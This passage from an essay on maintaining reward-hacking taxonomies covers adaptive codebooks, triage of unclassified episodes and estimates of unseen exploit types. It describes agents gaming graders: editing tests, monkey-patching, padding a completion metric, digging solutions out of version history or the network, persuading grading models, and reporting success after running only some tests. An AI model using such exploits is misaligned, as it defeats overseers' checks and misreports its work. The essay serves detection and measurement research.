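4. Four model judges independently label five episodes that the earlier steps did not use, and then discuss their differences. The list passes if the average kappa between pairs of judges reaches 0.75 and a separate measure of coverage reaches 0.70.
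5. If the list fails, AdaMAST merges overlapping categories, adds missing ones or relabels those whose boundaries have shifted, and the judges try again on new episodes, for up to five rounds.
6. When the agent system changes later, AdaMAST checks the list against recent episodes and proposes the same kinds of edit.

Cemri and colleagues point out that the agreement gate tests whether judges apply the list consistently and cannot establish that the categories are correct. The gate also calculates kappa only for the three headings, so judges could pass while disagreeing about the categories underneath, which are the ones that change.

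In its longest run, on olympiad mathematics problems, AdaMAST revised its list of categories three times in 97 iterations, reducing it from 36 to 16. At least 20 of the original categories must have disappeared or merged with others, so few trends in individual categories could have continued through the run.

### How the adaptive lists performed

Cemri and colleagues compared AdaMAST's categories with expert judgement on TRAIL, a set of 117 episodes that four software engineers had labelled using 20 hand-made categories. Four model judges labelled the same episodes with the hand-made list and with 29 categories from AdaMAST. Surprisingly, the judges agreed more with the engineers when using AdaMAST's categories (kappa 0.682) than when using the engineers' own list (0.516).

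The comparison is coarse, though. It reduces every label to one of three areas (reasoning, planning or system) and counts an area if any of the four judges marks it. When two judges had to mark an area, kappa for AdaMAST's list fell to 0.500, and the paper gives no such figure for the hand-made list. On the 20 original categories, agreement with the experts was only about 0.34. AdaMAST's list may well be better for sorting failures into broad areas, but the test is weak evidence for its individual categories.

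In practical tests, the fixed MAST list often did nearly as well. The researchers used the lists to give feedback to a program that redesigns agents, to prompt agents to check their own work, and to choose the best of five attempts at a task.

| Test | Neither list | MAST | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning agents for olympiad mathematics | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Self-checks during software repair, Claude Code | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
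| Self-checks during software repair, SWE-agent | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Choosing among attempts, Terminus 2 | 61.8% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Choosing among attempts, Claude Code | 57.5% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Choosing among attempts, ForgeCode | 81.8% | 88.8% | 89.9% |

In the first and third rows, "neither list" means that the agent or the redesigning program got free-text feedback instead. AdaMAST did best every time, but by only one task out of 50 with SWE-agent and one out of 89 with ForgeCode. A list made for another domain could also do well. Choosing among Terminus 2's attempts at command-line tasks with the olympiad mathematics list gave 74.2%, slightly more than the 73.0% with the list made for those tasks. The selection software could ignore unhelpful categories and rely on general features of the logs.

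The three headings may have contributed nothing to these results. Over three repeats, the full taxonomy beat a flat list by 3.3 percentage points on 30 mathematics problems and by 1.7 points on 40 science problems. That is about one problem per repeat on the first set and less than one on the second, and Cemri and colleagues consider neither difference conclusive. But the experiment measured how much the agents improved and did not test whether headings keep counts comparable between versions, which is the main reason to fix them in a reward-hacking taxonomy.

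### Different behaviour or different names

The main argument against a single frozen list is that AdaMAST's lists for different domains have little in common. Cemri and colleagues compared lists for six domains using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of categories two lists share by the number of distinct categories in both together. The average was 0.14, the same as for two lists of 20 categories that share five of their 35 distinct categories. The researchers argue that if one checklist were enough, AdaMAST would keep producing the same one.

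A low index could also mean that the lists use different names for the same behaviour, and the paper gives no rule for deciding when two categories match. The list for mathematics problems includes "premature reasoning truncation", in which the agent stops before it reaches a final answer. The list for command-line tasks includes "premature termination", in which the episode ends before the task is complete. A person might well merge the two. On TRAIL, comparing names would have shown almost no overlap between AdaMAST's 29 categories and the hand-made ones, but a model judge found a clear hand-made counterpart for 28 of the 29. Six of those 28 matched the same hand-made category.

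The low figure is also partly a result of the design, because domain-specific categories are supposed to differ between domains, and role-specific ones often belong to roles that another system lacks. Only 35 of the 126 categories in the six lists are system-level. Based on the published list lengths, if every pair shared as many system-level categories as possible and nothing else, the average index would be only about 0.14. Among system-level categories alone, the published average is 0.47. It is 0.50 when the researchers reduce each list to a fixed set of general failures, such as looping and format errors.

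Repeating the procedure within one domain would help separate the two explanations. If AdaMAST built two lists from different samples of the same system's episodes, and they overlapped no more than lists from different domains do, much of the variation would have to come from naming or chance. Cemri and colleagues report no such test. The 0.14 figure is therefore poor evidence that every environment needs its own reward-hacking taxonomy, although the higher figures suggest that some general headings can be reused across environments.

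### What to fix for reward hacks

AdaMAST would need changes to work for reward hacks, because the grader scores a successful hack as good work. In the redesign experiments, AdaMAST diagnosed failed runs and revised its list when scores stopped improving. But a new exploit usually raises the score, as in the weekend jump that Poolside's engineers noticed. A maintainer who borrows the method should include high-scoring episodes and treat a sudden gain as a reason to look for missing categories.

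Categories for general failures can also mix reward hacking with carelessness. One of AdaMAST's lists for software repair has a category for agents that run only some of the tests and report overall success. A model judge assigned this category to 61 of 150 sessions. Some of those agents may have tried to pass off unfinished work and others may have misread the output, but both kinds get the same label.

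AdaMAST's headings correspond to repairs, and the closest equivalent in a reward-hacking codebook is the target facet. Models can find many new ways to attack the grader without creating a new target, so the list of targets should change rarely. Most new exploits will appear in the means facet, so it should stay open to revision. The rule for what counts as a reward hack should also stay fixed, because changing it, for example by starting to count heuristic solutions, can hide any real trend.

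Even the list of targets may occasionally need a new entry. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a system outside their own environment, apparently to cheat on a test. A list that names only parts of the environment has no obvious place for that attack.

### Running two codebooks at once

Fixed headings don't let people track individual techniques over time, so a maintainer can keep two codebooks for that purpose. The reporting codebook stays frozen between releases, and every published rate comes from it. The working codebook changes whenever coders find something it describes badly, and engineers use it for repairs and for filtering training data. The maintainer moves the changes that have proved useful into a new reporting codebook on a date announced in advance.

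There seems to be no published trial of this arrangement for reward hacks, but Cemri and colleagues separated the two uses in a similar way. AdaMAST revised its olympiad list while helping to redesign the agents. Afterwards, the researchers compared four versions of the agent system by applying the final list unchanged to each. The main failure labels fell from 107 for the starting system to 55 for the one AdaMAST had guided. Revisions to the list cannot explain the fall, because the same list was used throughout.

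Suppose a team finds 400 reward hacks a month and releases a reporting codebook every quarter. In January, coders notice that a model has begun to talk a grading model into higher scores, and no entry under "means" covers persuasion. They add one to the working codebook the same day. Until April, the team reports these episodes with the grader as the "target" and "other" as the "means". If there are 60 such episodes that quarter, the published table includes them under "other", with a note explaining why. In April, the team gives persuasion its own line and recodes a sample of earlier episodes so that readers can connect the old and new figures.

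Coding every hack under both codebooks on all four facets would take 1,600 extra decisions a month. If the codebooks differ only in their entries for means, 400 are enough, and software can copy a label across when its entry and the neighbouring entries have not changed. Using a model judge for the second coding is cheap. Cemri and colleagues paid less than $5 for 150 sessions, with one GPT-5 call each, and at that price the quarter's 1,200 episodes would cost at most about $40. Having people reread a tenth of the episodes would cost far more, because it takes 20 hours at ten minutes an episode.

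The team should decide once whether each episode is a hack, before anyone applies either codebook. Otherwise the two codebooks may produce different totals. A judge that first works through a growing list of hacks might also flag episodes that contain none. In an experiment by Cemri and colleagues, a model had to check runs on mathematics problems against every failure category before predicting whether each run had succeeded. Its accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points because it predicted failure for too many successful runs.

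Scheduled releases also delay changes. If changes turn up evenly through the year, the average delay is about six weeks with quarterly releases and six months with annual ones. More frequent releases shorten the delay but leave shorter unbroken series and require more recoding. AdaMAST also requires at least ten iterations between revisions, but that number comes from a search lasting 40 to 100 iterations and doesn't help in choosing a calendar schedule. Quarterly releases are a reasonable start for a developer that trains models continuously, and a group that publishes one trend a year can release annually. In either case, the taxonomy release should not coincide with a new model, because a jump in the rate could then come from either the model or the codebook.

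### Changes that cannot wait for the release date

Most urgent work does not involve the reporting codebook. If a new hack is earning reward in a training run, the team has to repair the environment and remove the affected episodes at once, and it can do both with the working codebook. The team can usually wait to give an exploit its own category in the reporting codebook if the published total already counts it under "other".

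The maintainer should change the reporting codebook early when its figures would mislead someone who is about to act on them. Suppose that a week before a developer decides whether to release a model, the team finds that one entry counts agents that delete test files after passing honestly, and that these episodes make up a third of the model's reported hacks. Leaving the error in place until April would keep the series consistent, but the developer would be relying on a number the team knows is wrong. It is just as urgent to correct the codebook when the fixed rule for what counts as a hack excludes a new exploit, because those episodes are not counted even under "other" and the total is too low.

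An early release should change only the faulty entry and report the affected rate under both the old and new wording. Other pending changes can stay in the working codebook until the next scheduled release.

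## Handling episodes that fit no category

A maintainer can wait until the next release to add a new category only if coders label new exploits "other" in the meantime. If the codebook has no such option, or coders avoid it, they are likely to put a new exploit in the nearest category, which inflates that category's count, or to code it as honest work, which lowers the total number of hacks recorded.

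### What coders do with a closed list

Both errors turned up in an experiment in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026). An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The instructions for the model judges described two ways to cheat: removing unfinished orders from the list, and marking orders complete without evidence. In the test episodes, a scripted agent instead added orders that were not part of the task and completed those, so that the unfinished orders made up a smaller share of the list.

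Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of these episodes (5 in the first study and 25 in a replication). One version of its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, and its answer options included "other gaming". Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but treated the episode as unfinished work. A small Llama model, given the full log, flagged all 25 episodes in the replication and none of 25 honest ones. But each time it claimed that the agent had removed required orders, so it apparently mistook the new exploit for a listed one. Both studies tested a single scripted exploit in an artificial task, and Gemini ran with minimal reasoning, so a stronger judge might do better.

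Broad categories make the first error more likely. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had a model judge find the step at which an agent's run became unrecoverable and choose one of nine causes. On retail customer-service tasks, a judge that had only a checklist of definitions used "Instruction/Plan Adherence Failure" as a catch-all. When the researchers also gave it a log of broken rules with evidence, its accuracy on cases where the agent had misunderstood the user rose from 5.6% to 61.1%, though there were only six such episodes, each judged three times. A catch-all that absorbs failures belonging to another category would probably also absorb failures that fit no category.

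*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted 705 reports of failing language-model software by hand, partly to avoid the risk that a model would push new kinds of failure into generic categories. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) measured a similar tendency. It removed the correct answer from multiple-choice mathematics questions and told nine models to abstain if no remaining option was valid. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of their answers. Not knowing the answer explains only part of this, because the range was 8.6% to 45.5% on questions that each model had consistently answered correctly before.

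### Letting coders reject every category

Open-set recognition lets a classifier reject an input as belonging to none of its known classes, whereas an ordinary classifier has to choose one of them. *Open-Set Living Need Prediction with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the problem to work by Scheirer and colleagues in the 2010s, and credits Bendale and Boult with an early method that rejected inputs when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. Much of the early research dealt with images, but the problem also arises with text. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a document is by one of several known writers or by an impostor.

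A stricter threshold makes the classifier reject more unfamiliar inputs, but also more familiar ones. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a system that identifies which language model is running an AI agent. In one test, its developers treated 20 models as known and 5 as unknown, and set the threshold to reject about 5% of inputs from known models by mistake. The system detected 89.9% of inputs from unknown models and correctly identified 94.7% of those from known models.

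Even error rates this low would leave a maintainer with many false alarms, because new hacks are rare. If a judge with the same error rates coded 1,000 hacks, 15 of them new, it would reject about 13 of the new ones and 49 of the other 985. Nearly four in five of the rejected episodes would need no new category, so someone has to read all the rejected episodes before the maintainer concludes anything from how many there are.

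Nobody has examples of exploits that models have yet to find, so the threshold has to be set on known ones. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for chat services that should turn away requests outside their scope. It calibrates the threshold on in-scope requests alone, then checks whether the rejections in a separate stream of requests add up to evidence that some are out of scope. A maintainer could similarly set a judge's threshold so that it rejects 5% of episodes with settled labels, then look into any new model whose episodes it rejects at a much higher rate.

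A confidence threshold works badly when a new exploit closely resembles an old one. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) report in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that image classifiers confidently assign unknown inputs to the known classes they resemble. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular class the classifier has chosen, and it greatly reduced these errors in tests on images. The "required evidence" field in a reward-hacking codebook can serve the same purpose. For example, a judge should reject the label "edits the tests" for the altered libraries that Baker and colleagues reported, however confident the judge is, because the log contains no changed test file.

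Confidence can also mislead when a judge spreads its probability over a fixed list. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) studied three models that return a probability for every option, with the probabilities adding up to 1. When no option was correct, two of the models still answered every time, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. A list for such a judge needs a "none of these" option.

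The wording of the instructions matters too. Kim and Jung tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on questions it had consistently answered correctly. It chose an invalid option 31.2% of the time when they told it only about the penalty for wrong answers, and 9.1% when they also told it to abstain if no listed option was valid. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A codebook should therefore say explicitly that an episode may fit no category.

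*CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, used a model judge to sort failed runs into nine categories. The prompt asked the judge to err on the side of including a category and to write "OTHER" only "when truly nothing fits". The judge used "OTHER" in fewer than 0.5% of runs. Categories as broad as "Incorrect Reasoning" may cover almost everything, or the judge may have stretched them because of the prompt, so the low figure is weak evidence that the list is complete.

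Long lists of categories seem to make it harder to recognize that an item fits none of them. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), all the language models got better at spotting remarks outside the list when the researchers shortened it. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a way to shorten a list automatically. A small classifier handles the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model, which sees only the most likely labels and an "out of scope" option. This could help with a codebook as long as TRACE's, which has 54 subcategories. The shortlist may leave out the correct category, however, so whoever reviews a rejected episode should have the whole codebook.

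The same system's training method can be adapted to test a judge. Its developers had no real out-of-scope examples, so they took ordinary ones, removed the correct label from the options, and trained the model to answer "out of scope". A maintainer can delete the entry for monkey-patching, give the judge 50 monkey-patching episodes, and count how many it leaves unclassified. If it assigns 40 of them to "editing files", a low count of unclassified episodes from that judge is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete. The test is probably easier than real use, because monkey-patching probably appeared in the judge's training data, while an exploit that nobody has described could not have.

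### Four reasons for leaving an episode unclassified

Coders may leave an episode unclassified because the codebook lacks a category or because the log lacks information. The International Classification of Diseases has "other specified" codes for conditions that the medical record describes but that have no code of their own, and "unspecified" codes for records that give too little detail. The US National Vulnerability Database, which catalogues security flaws in software, likewise has one label for weaknesses outside its list of types and another for reports with insufficient information. A rise in "other specified" cases suggests that the list is out of date, while a rise in "unspecified" cases suggests that the records are poor.

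A reward-hacking codebook also needs an outcome for when coders disagree about whether an episode is a hack. If the codebook has separate facets, it needs another for episodes that fit on one facet but not on another.

| Outcome | When to use it | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | The log does not show what the model did | The score jumps, but the commands that ran just before are missing | Recover the log or rerun the work under a clean grader; otherwise leave the episode out of the hack total |
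| Known technique, new target | An entry covers the means, but none covers the target | The model monkey-patches the clock that limits its working time | Record the means as usual and the target as "other" |
| Disputed | Readers agree on what happened but not on whether it is a hack | A rough shortcut passes every test but would fail on other inputs | Apply the fixed rule for what counts as a hack, and record the decision |
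| Apparently new | Readers agree that it is a hack, and no entry describes the means | The agent adds easy orders to raise its completion rate | Keep a description for the next revision |

The disputed cases are often shortcuts that happen to work. In three runs that Gabor and colleagues examined, Claude Code used a heuristic that passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. They counted these runs as reward hacking, although they classed other heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour only. By contrast, the judge in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* labels a solution "heuristic" when nobody can fully verify it but it shows no sign of having been built around the tests, and the paper doesn't count such solutions as hacks.

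Readers can also reach different verdicts because they have seen different evidence. The same paper's two detection methods, for example, draw on different evidence and sometimes disagree. Before two readers argue about a definition, it helps to check that both have seen the same files.

Disputed episodes, like heuristic solutions, need their own line in published figures. If 2,000 episodes contain 380 agreed hacks and 20 disputed ones, the hacking rate is 20% if the disputed episodes count as hacks and 19% if they don't. A later maintainer who settled the disputes differently could accidentally produce a small trend.

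### A triage procedure

In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), annotators could propose changes to the codebook while they worked. The study examined why coding agents fail to fix software bugs, and one of its subcategories covers agents that loosen a failing test, which would count as grader manipulation in a reward-hacking codebook. Four annotators coded 150 cases, with two of them independently coding each case. An annotator who found something the codebook didn't cover could flag it and propose a new label, a deletion or a changed definition. The annotation software notified all four at once, any of them could confirm the proposal, and the group reviewed proposals as they came in. A senior researcher settled the remaining disagreements.

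This is a good way to collect proposals, but confirming them immediately would change the categories halfway through a reporting period. For reward hacks, the same process can feed a list of unclassified episodes instead:

1. The coder writes two or three sentences on what the model did, what it attacked and which lines of the log show it, without using category names. The coder also names the nearest entry and says why it doesn't fit.
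2. A second reader, who has not seen the coder's notes, tries to classify the episode with the full codebook. If this reader finds an entry that fits and the coder agrees, the episode leaves the list, and the maintainer notes which entry was hard to find or apply.
3. If it is unclear whether the action raised the score, software undoes the action and calculates the score again.
4. The two readers choose one of the four outcomes by a fixed deadline, such as a week after the episode was flagged. If they disagree, a third person decides.
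5. For an apparently new hack, the readers compare their description with earlier ones and give matching episodes the same provisional name. Whether that name becomes a category is a decision for the next revision.

Kezendirane labelled episodes with a calculation like the one in step 3. For the agent that added easy orders, the software removed every order outside the task and recalculated the completion rate. This avoids arguments about what the agent intended, but it cannot distinguish a deliberate exploit from confusion. It works only when software can undo the action in question without changing the rest of the episode.

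The descriptions are useful even for episodes that a judge has cleared. In the replication, Kezendirane varied the prompt and the amount of evidence, and collected 100 explanations from Gemini for the 25 episodes with added orders. A keyword search found that 82 of the explanations mentioned the work on orders outside the task. All 100 verdicts were wrong, but anyone who read the explanations could have found the exploit. A maintainer should ask the judge for a short description of every high-scoring episode, then search the descriptions for unusual actions.

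Annotators working for Barke and colleagues spent 20 to 24 minutes on each trajectory. At 22 minutes each, a second reader would need about 23 hours for the 62 episodes rejected in the earlier example. A team that does not have that time can read a random sample and report the likely total, but it should read every episode in which the score rose sharply. If the episodes are about to enter a training run, a week is also too long to wait, and the team can set the whole list aside and decide later which to restore.

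### When new categories stop appearing

Researchers who build categories from cases often stop when further cases no longer require a new category, a point they call saturation. Liu and colleagues drafted their codebook from 50 runs of one tool. They then coded 150 failures from three tools, refining some definitions but adding no categories. All three tools used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on tasks from one benchmark. The result is therefore little evidence of what another model would do, and in reward hacking a new model is usually the reason for revising the codebook.

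Barke and colleagues tested their failure categories on runs from other task domains. To build the categories, three annotators read failed runs from retail customer service, cloud-service incidents and open-ended web tasks, and wrote a short description of each failure. They merged similar descriptions into categories until new runs added nothing, then used the resulting nine categories, without changing them, to code 45 more runs from nine other domains. The annotators found the categories adequate, but two of the nine domains came from the same dataset as the web tasks, so those runs were not entirely independent. The published percentages also account for only 44 of the 45 runs.

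Even when a test of this size succeeds, the taxonomy may still lack categories. If all 45 runs had fit, 6.4% of all failures could still fit no category, because at that rate 45 runs in a row would all fit about one time in twenty. For 150 cases, the figure is 2%. A developer that finds 400 hacks a month could then see eight a month that fit no category, despite a claim of saturation based on 150 cases.

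Saturation also depends on how broad the categories are and what the coders are looking for. Barke and colleagues ran their judge on all 1,022 episodes in the collection published with MAST, the list of 14 multi-agent failures. The judge gave about 78 episodes (7.6%) a label that has no counterpart in MAST. Nobody checked these labels by hand, but they suggest that a second team with different questions can find gaps in a list even on the episodes published with it.

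### Estimating what nobody has seen

A maintainer can estimate how likely the next hack is to be of an unseen type. Ecologists have the same problem when they have caught some of the species in a forest and want to know about the rest. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to find faults. It treats kinds of program behaviour as species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one, using an estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

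The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next hack will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of hacks observed. Suppose that six types occur only once in a collection of 400 hacks. If any one of those six hacks were set aside, its type would not appear among the other 399, so it would count as new. This is true of only six of the 400 hacks, so the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new type is 6/400, or 1.5%.

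The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the share of all hacks that belong to type i. The chance that hack number n is the first of its type is the sum, over all types, of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of types that appear exactly once among n hacks is n times that sum. Dividing the number of types seen exactly once by n therefore estimates the chance that hack number n is a new type, and doesn't require knowing the shares.

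The estimate works only if coders sort the unclassified episodes by type. Suppose that four of the six types seen once appear to be new hacks, all different from one another. If the coders lump these together as "other", that category has four episodes, only two types seen once remain, and the estimate drops from 1.5% to 0.5%. Episodes with too little evidence to identify their type should stay out of the calculation.

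The calculation also needs adjusting when hacks have several labels. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that one test input can belong to several species, and one hack can likewise be both hard-coding and monkey-patching. The calculation then gives the expected number of new categories in the next hack, not the chance that it has any. For rare categories the two are nearly equal. A separate estimate for each facet is clearer, starting with the means facet, where most new exploits appear.

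A second estimate, Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the number of types not yet seen. It is the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. With six types seen once and three seen twice, that is 36/6, or six unseen types. If all the rare types are equally common and each turns up λ times on average, the numbers of types seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, and the formula gives exactly the number seen zero times. If some types are rarer than others, there are more unseen types than the formula gives, so six is a minimum.

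The two estimates are consistent. If at least six unseen types share 1.5% of all hacks, each accounts for at most 0.25% on average, or one hack in 400. But Chao1 is sensitive to small counts, so it is better evidence that types are missing than of how many. If two types had been seen twice instead of three, the minimum would be nine, and with four it would be 4.5.

### When a new model arrives

The Good–Turing estimate applies to further hacks from the same source. A new model hacks differently, so the estimate no longer predicts its behavior, but it can still be used to check whether the codebook fits. If the new model hacked like the old one, 1.5 of its first 100 hacks should fit no category. If seven do, the new model's hacks almost certainly differ from the old model's, because with a 1.5% chance for each hack, the probability of seven or more is about 0.1%.

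The 1.5% is uncertain because it rests on only six types. If the true chance were 3%, seven or more misfits would occur about 3% of the time, which is still unusual but less conclusive. The result would also be less conclusive if three of the seven episodes turned out to have too little evidence, since four or more misfits would occur about 6% of the time at the 1.5% rate. The maintainer should finish the second readings before announcing that the codebook is out of date.

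After such a result, the maintainer needs a new estimate from the new model's own hacks. Suppose five of the seven misfits use the same technique and the other two are each unlike anything else. By the same leave-one-out reasoning, the chance that the next hack will match neither the codebook nor any of these 100 hacks is about 2/100, or 2%. A new training run, set of tasks or detector can also change the mix of hacks and require a new estimate.

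### Repeated attempts at the same task

Both estimates also assume that each hack is an independent draw. In reinforcement learning, a model usually attempts the same task many times, and a hack that depends on a flaw in that task may turn up in several attempts. It then doesn't count as a type seen once, even though it has appeared in only one task, so the collection looks more complete than it is.

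A simple remedy is to count tasks instead of episodes. Suppose the 400 hacks came from 50 tasks, with eight hacked attempts at each. Six types appear in only one episode each, and four others appear several times but only within one task each. Ten types are therefore each confined to a single task, and the same reasoning gives 10/50, or one new type for every five new tasks. The episode count gives a 12% chance of finding a new type in eight more hacks, which implies at most one new type for about every eight tasks. Repetition also affects the comparison with a new model. If the five matching misfits were all attempts at one task, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

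Training complicates this further because a successful hack can spread, as two hacks did before Baker and colleagues patched them. If a third of the hacks in a log are copies of one such exploit, there are fewer chances to see anything else, and an estimate from that log describes the model only as it was during that part of training. A maintainer can draw separate samples from early and late in the run and check whether they give similar results.

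### Hacks that the detector misses

These estimates cover only hacks that somebody has detected. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors on data from six public collections. Detection rates for the four strongest models with complete results were 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower in the two collections of long, tool-using episodes than in the others. The collections differ in many ways, so tool use may not be the cause, but coding agents find many of their exploits in long episodes with tools.

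The hacks a detector misses are unlikely to be a random sample of all hacks. Gemini missed every episode with added orders, and if it had been the only detector, that exploit would have added nothing to the number of types seen once. The Good–Turing estimate could then have been close to zero while the model was using the exploit every day. To check for this, a maintainer can have people read a random sample of high-scoring episodes that the detector cleared. If they read 100 and find two hacks, about 2% of that group are missed hacks, though with only two cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Any hacks they find that fit no category should go through the same triage as other uncategorized episodes.

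## Deciding when to add, split, merge or retire a category

After triage, the maintainer has a list of apparently new hacks, each with two or three sentences describing what the model did. Many of these descriptions may be of the same exploit, so the maintainer has to group them before deciding whether the codebook needs to change.

### Grouping by hand

People can group thirty or forty descriptions of reward hacks in an afternoon. Two readers each sort the whole set, with task and model names removed, by what the model attacked and how, then compare results. If one reader has put ten descriptions together and the other has split them into two groups of five, each writes a one-sentence definition for each of their own groups and tests it on the other's groups. If neither reader can define a group in one sentence, it isn't ready to become a category.

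Each description should cover one exploit, because an episode often contains several. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reproduces a run in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was supposed to fix a Linux bug. The model searched the disk for newer source code, the project's version history for later changes, and the history's internal storage for changes that no branch led to. It also tried the network. A single description of that run would fit partly into several groups and make the boundaries between them less clear.

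### Clustering with a language model

When there are hundreds of descriptions, software can propose the groups:

1. A language model rewrites each description in a fixed form (what the agent was after, what it touched, what changed) and leaves out the subject of the task.
2. Software converts each rewritten description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
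3. A clustering program groups descriptions whose numbers are close together and leaves isolated ones ungrouped.
4. The language model proposes a name and a one-sentence definition for each group.
5. A person reads the members of each group, starting with those that fit it least well.

The main danger is that the software groups episodes by the subject of the task rather than by the exploit, which is why the rewriting step comes first. Suppose each description has twelve meaningful words, eight about the task and four about the exploit. Two date-function episodes with different exploits share eight words, while two episodes with the same exploit in different tasks share only four. A program that compares words will therefore group the two date-function episodes together. A program that compares embeddings takes meaning into account, but the embedding of a description that is mostly about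 dates will still mostly reflect dates.

Something similar can happen even when the descriptions list only commands. In Gui's experiment, all nine models inspected the installed software packages on one task. Such searches usually counted as a severe form of cheating, but this task was to repair a build failure, and Gui concluded that inspecting the packages was part of the repair. A clustering program would have put these episodes in a neat group even though they were honest.

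Comparing an episode with honest attempts at the same task helps to separate the exploit from the task. Deshpande and colleagues found that models recognise hacks better when they read several episodes side by side. GPT-5.2's detection score on TRACE rose from 45% on single episodes to 63% on batches, and all the models named the type of hack more accurately as the share of honest episodes in a batch grew from 25% to 90%. A maintainer can therefore show a model an unclassified episode next to a few honest ones and ask what is different. The batches have to be small, because models can read only a limited amount of text at once. Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten episodes because the limit for several of their models was 200,000 tokens (word fragments).

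People still need to check the descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models in that experiment scored 0.6 to 0.95 at naming exploits of the test suite, but only 0 to 0.4 on categories such as information leakage and tool abuse. Several new exploits from 2026 involve leaked information, so a clustering program may be working from wrong descriptions.

A maintainer can test the procedure on episodes that already have labels. If five known techniques are spread evenly over five tasks, the procedure should group the episodes by technique. TRACE's 268 hacked conversations could be used for this because they cover more than 37 engineering fields and carry category labels. However, a model wrote them to match those labels, so real episodes will be harder to sort. The quickest way to check a real group is to count the tasks and models in it. Twelve episodes from nine tasks probably share an exploit.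 If eleven of the twelve come from one task, someone has to read them to find out whether they share only a topic or all exploit a flaw in that task.

### Tests for a new category

A group of similar episodes should pass four tests before it gets its own category in the reporting codebook:

- **It recurs.** The exploit appears in at least two environments, or in models from two developers. Twenty attempts at the same flawed task count once.
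- **The existing facets cannot express it.** If the current answers for target and means describe the exploit when a coder combines them, the combination may be new but the codebook does not need another entry.
- **It calls for different detection or repair.** Someone who learns that an episode belongs to the category should do something that the nearest existing category would not have told them to do.
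- **Coders can apply it.** Two people who did not write the entry try it on about twenty episodes, including some near misses.

The working codebook can include a category that passes only the second and third tests, since engineers may need the name at once. For example, Kezendirane's scripted agent added easy orders to raise its completion rate. The target facet already covers attacks on a metric, but the means facet has no entry for adding easy orders, and the repair is to calculate the rate over the original orders. However, no other agent is known to have used the exploit, so published tables should keep it under "other".

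A single episode is enough to add a category when the exploit harmed people or systems outside the environment, or when it would defeat the grader on every task, because a second case could do serious damage. The maintainer adds a provisional entry immediately and reviews it at the next release. This exception waives only the requirement that the exploit recur, so a severe case that the existing facets already describe needs an urgent response but no new category.

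### Splitting, merging and retiring

A category needs splitting when it contains groups of hacks that people would detect or fix differently and that coders can tell apart from the log. Each group should be large enough to report, but size matters less than these differences, so a large category can stay whole if all its hacks need the same fix.

Merging two categories is right when coders confuse them and nobody would act differently depending on which one was chosen. In TRACE, Web Search Exploitation and Network Calls are likely candidates, since a solution fetched from the internet fits both. A maintainer could put all fetched solutions under Web Search Exploitation without losing anything.

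Confusion between categories is a poor reason on its own to merge them. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the same models three times, the runs agreed perfectly on some of TRACE's groups but only 57.1% of the time on Runtime Manipulation. That group includes filling a cache with expected results and starting extra processes to escape resource limits, which need different repairs. Merging it with a neighbouring group would improve agreement but hide this difference, so clearer definitions are worth trying first. A maintainer also shouldn't merge categories just because they often occur together. Test Modification and Test Case Targeting overlap more than any other pair in TRACE, but making test files read-only prevents only the first.

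A category becomes a candidate for retirement when it has been empty for several releases. It may be empty because models have stopped using the exploit, because the environment no longer allows it, or because the detector no longer finds it. A rare exploit can also be absent by chance. Even if none of 1,200 hacks belongs to a category, the category's true share could still be one in 400.

Fixing an environment is not enough to justify retiring a category either. The maintainers of SWE-bench removed later changes from the version history in their task images, but Jain reports that Cursor was using older images, where Opus 4.8 Max found the solution in the history in 9% of episodes. Results from a single environment can also mislead. Gui ran Opus 4.8 three times on each of twenty tasks in a sealed environment, saw no cheating, and inferred that recent Claude models no longer had the problem.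 But in Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 Max looked up most of its solutions. The two tests differed in settings, tools and network access, any of which could explain the gap. If the category had been retired after Gui's result, the taxonomy would have had no place for Cursor's episodes.

Marking an empty category as dormant is safer than deleting it. Coders no longer see it in the main list, but its definition stays in the codebook, and the maintainer restores it if a new episode fits.

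### Few broad categories or many narrow ones

Broad categories give steadier counts. If a category grows from 10 episodes to 15 between two quarters, the increase is weak evidence of a real change, because chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 5. If a broader category grows from 100 to 150, chance typically accounts for about 16, so the increase is probably real. Broad categories are also easier for coders to apply, since there are fewer boundaries to remember, and they need revising less often because a new technique often fits an existing description.

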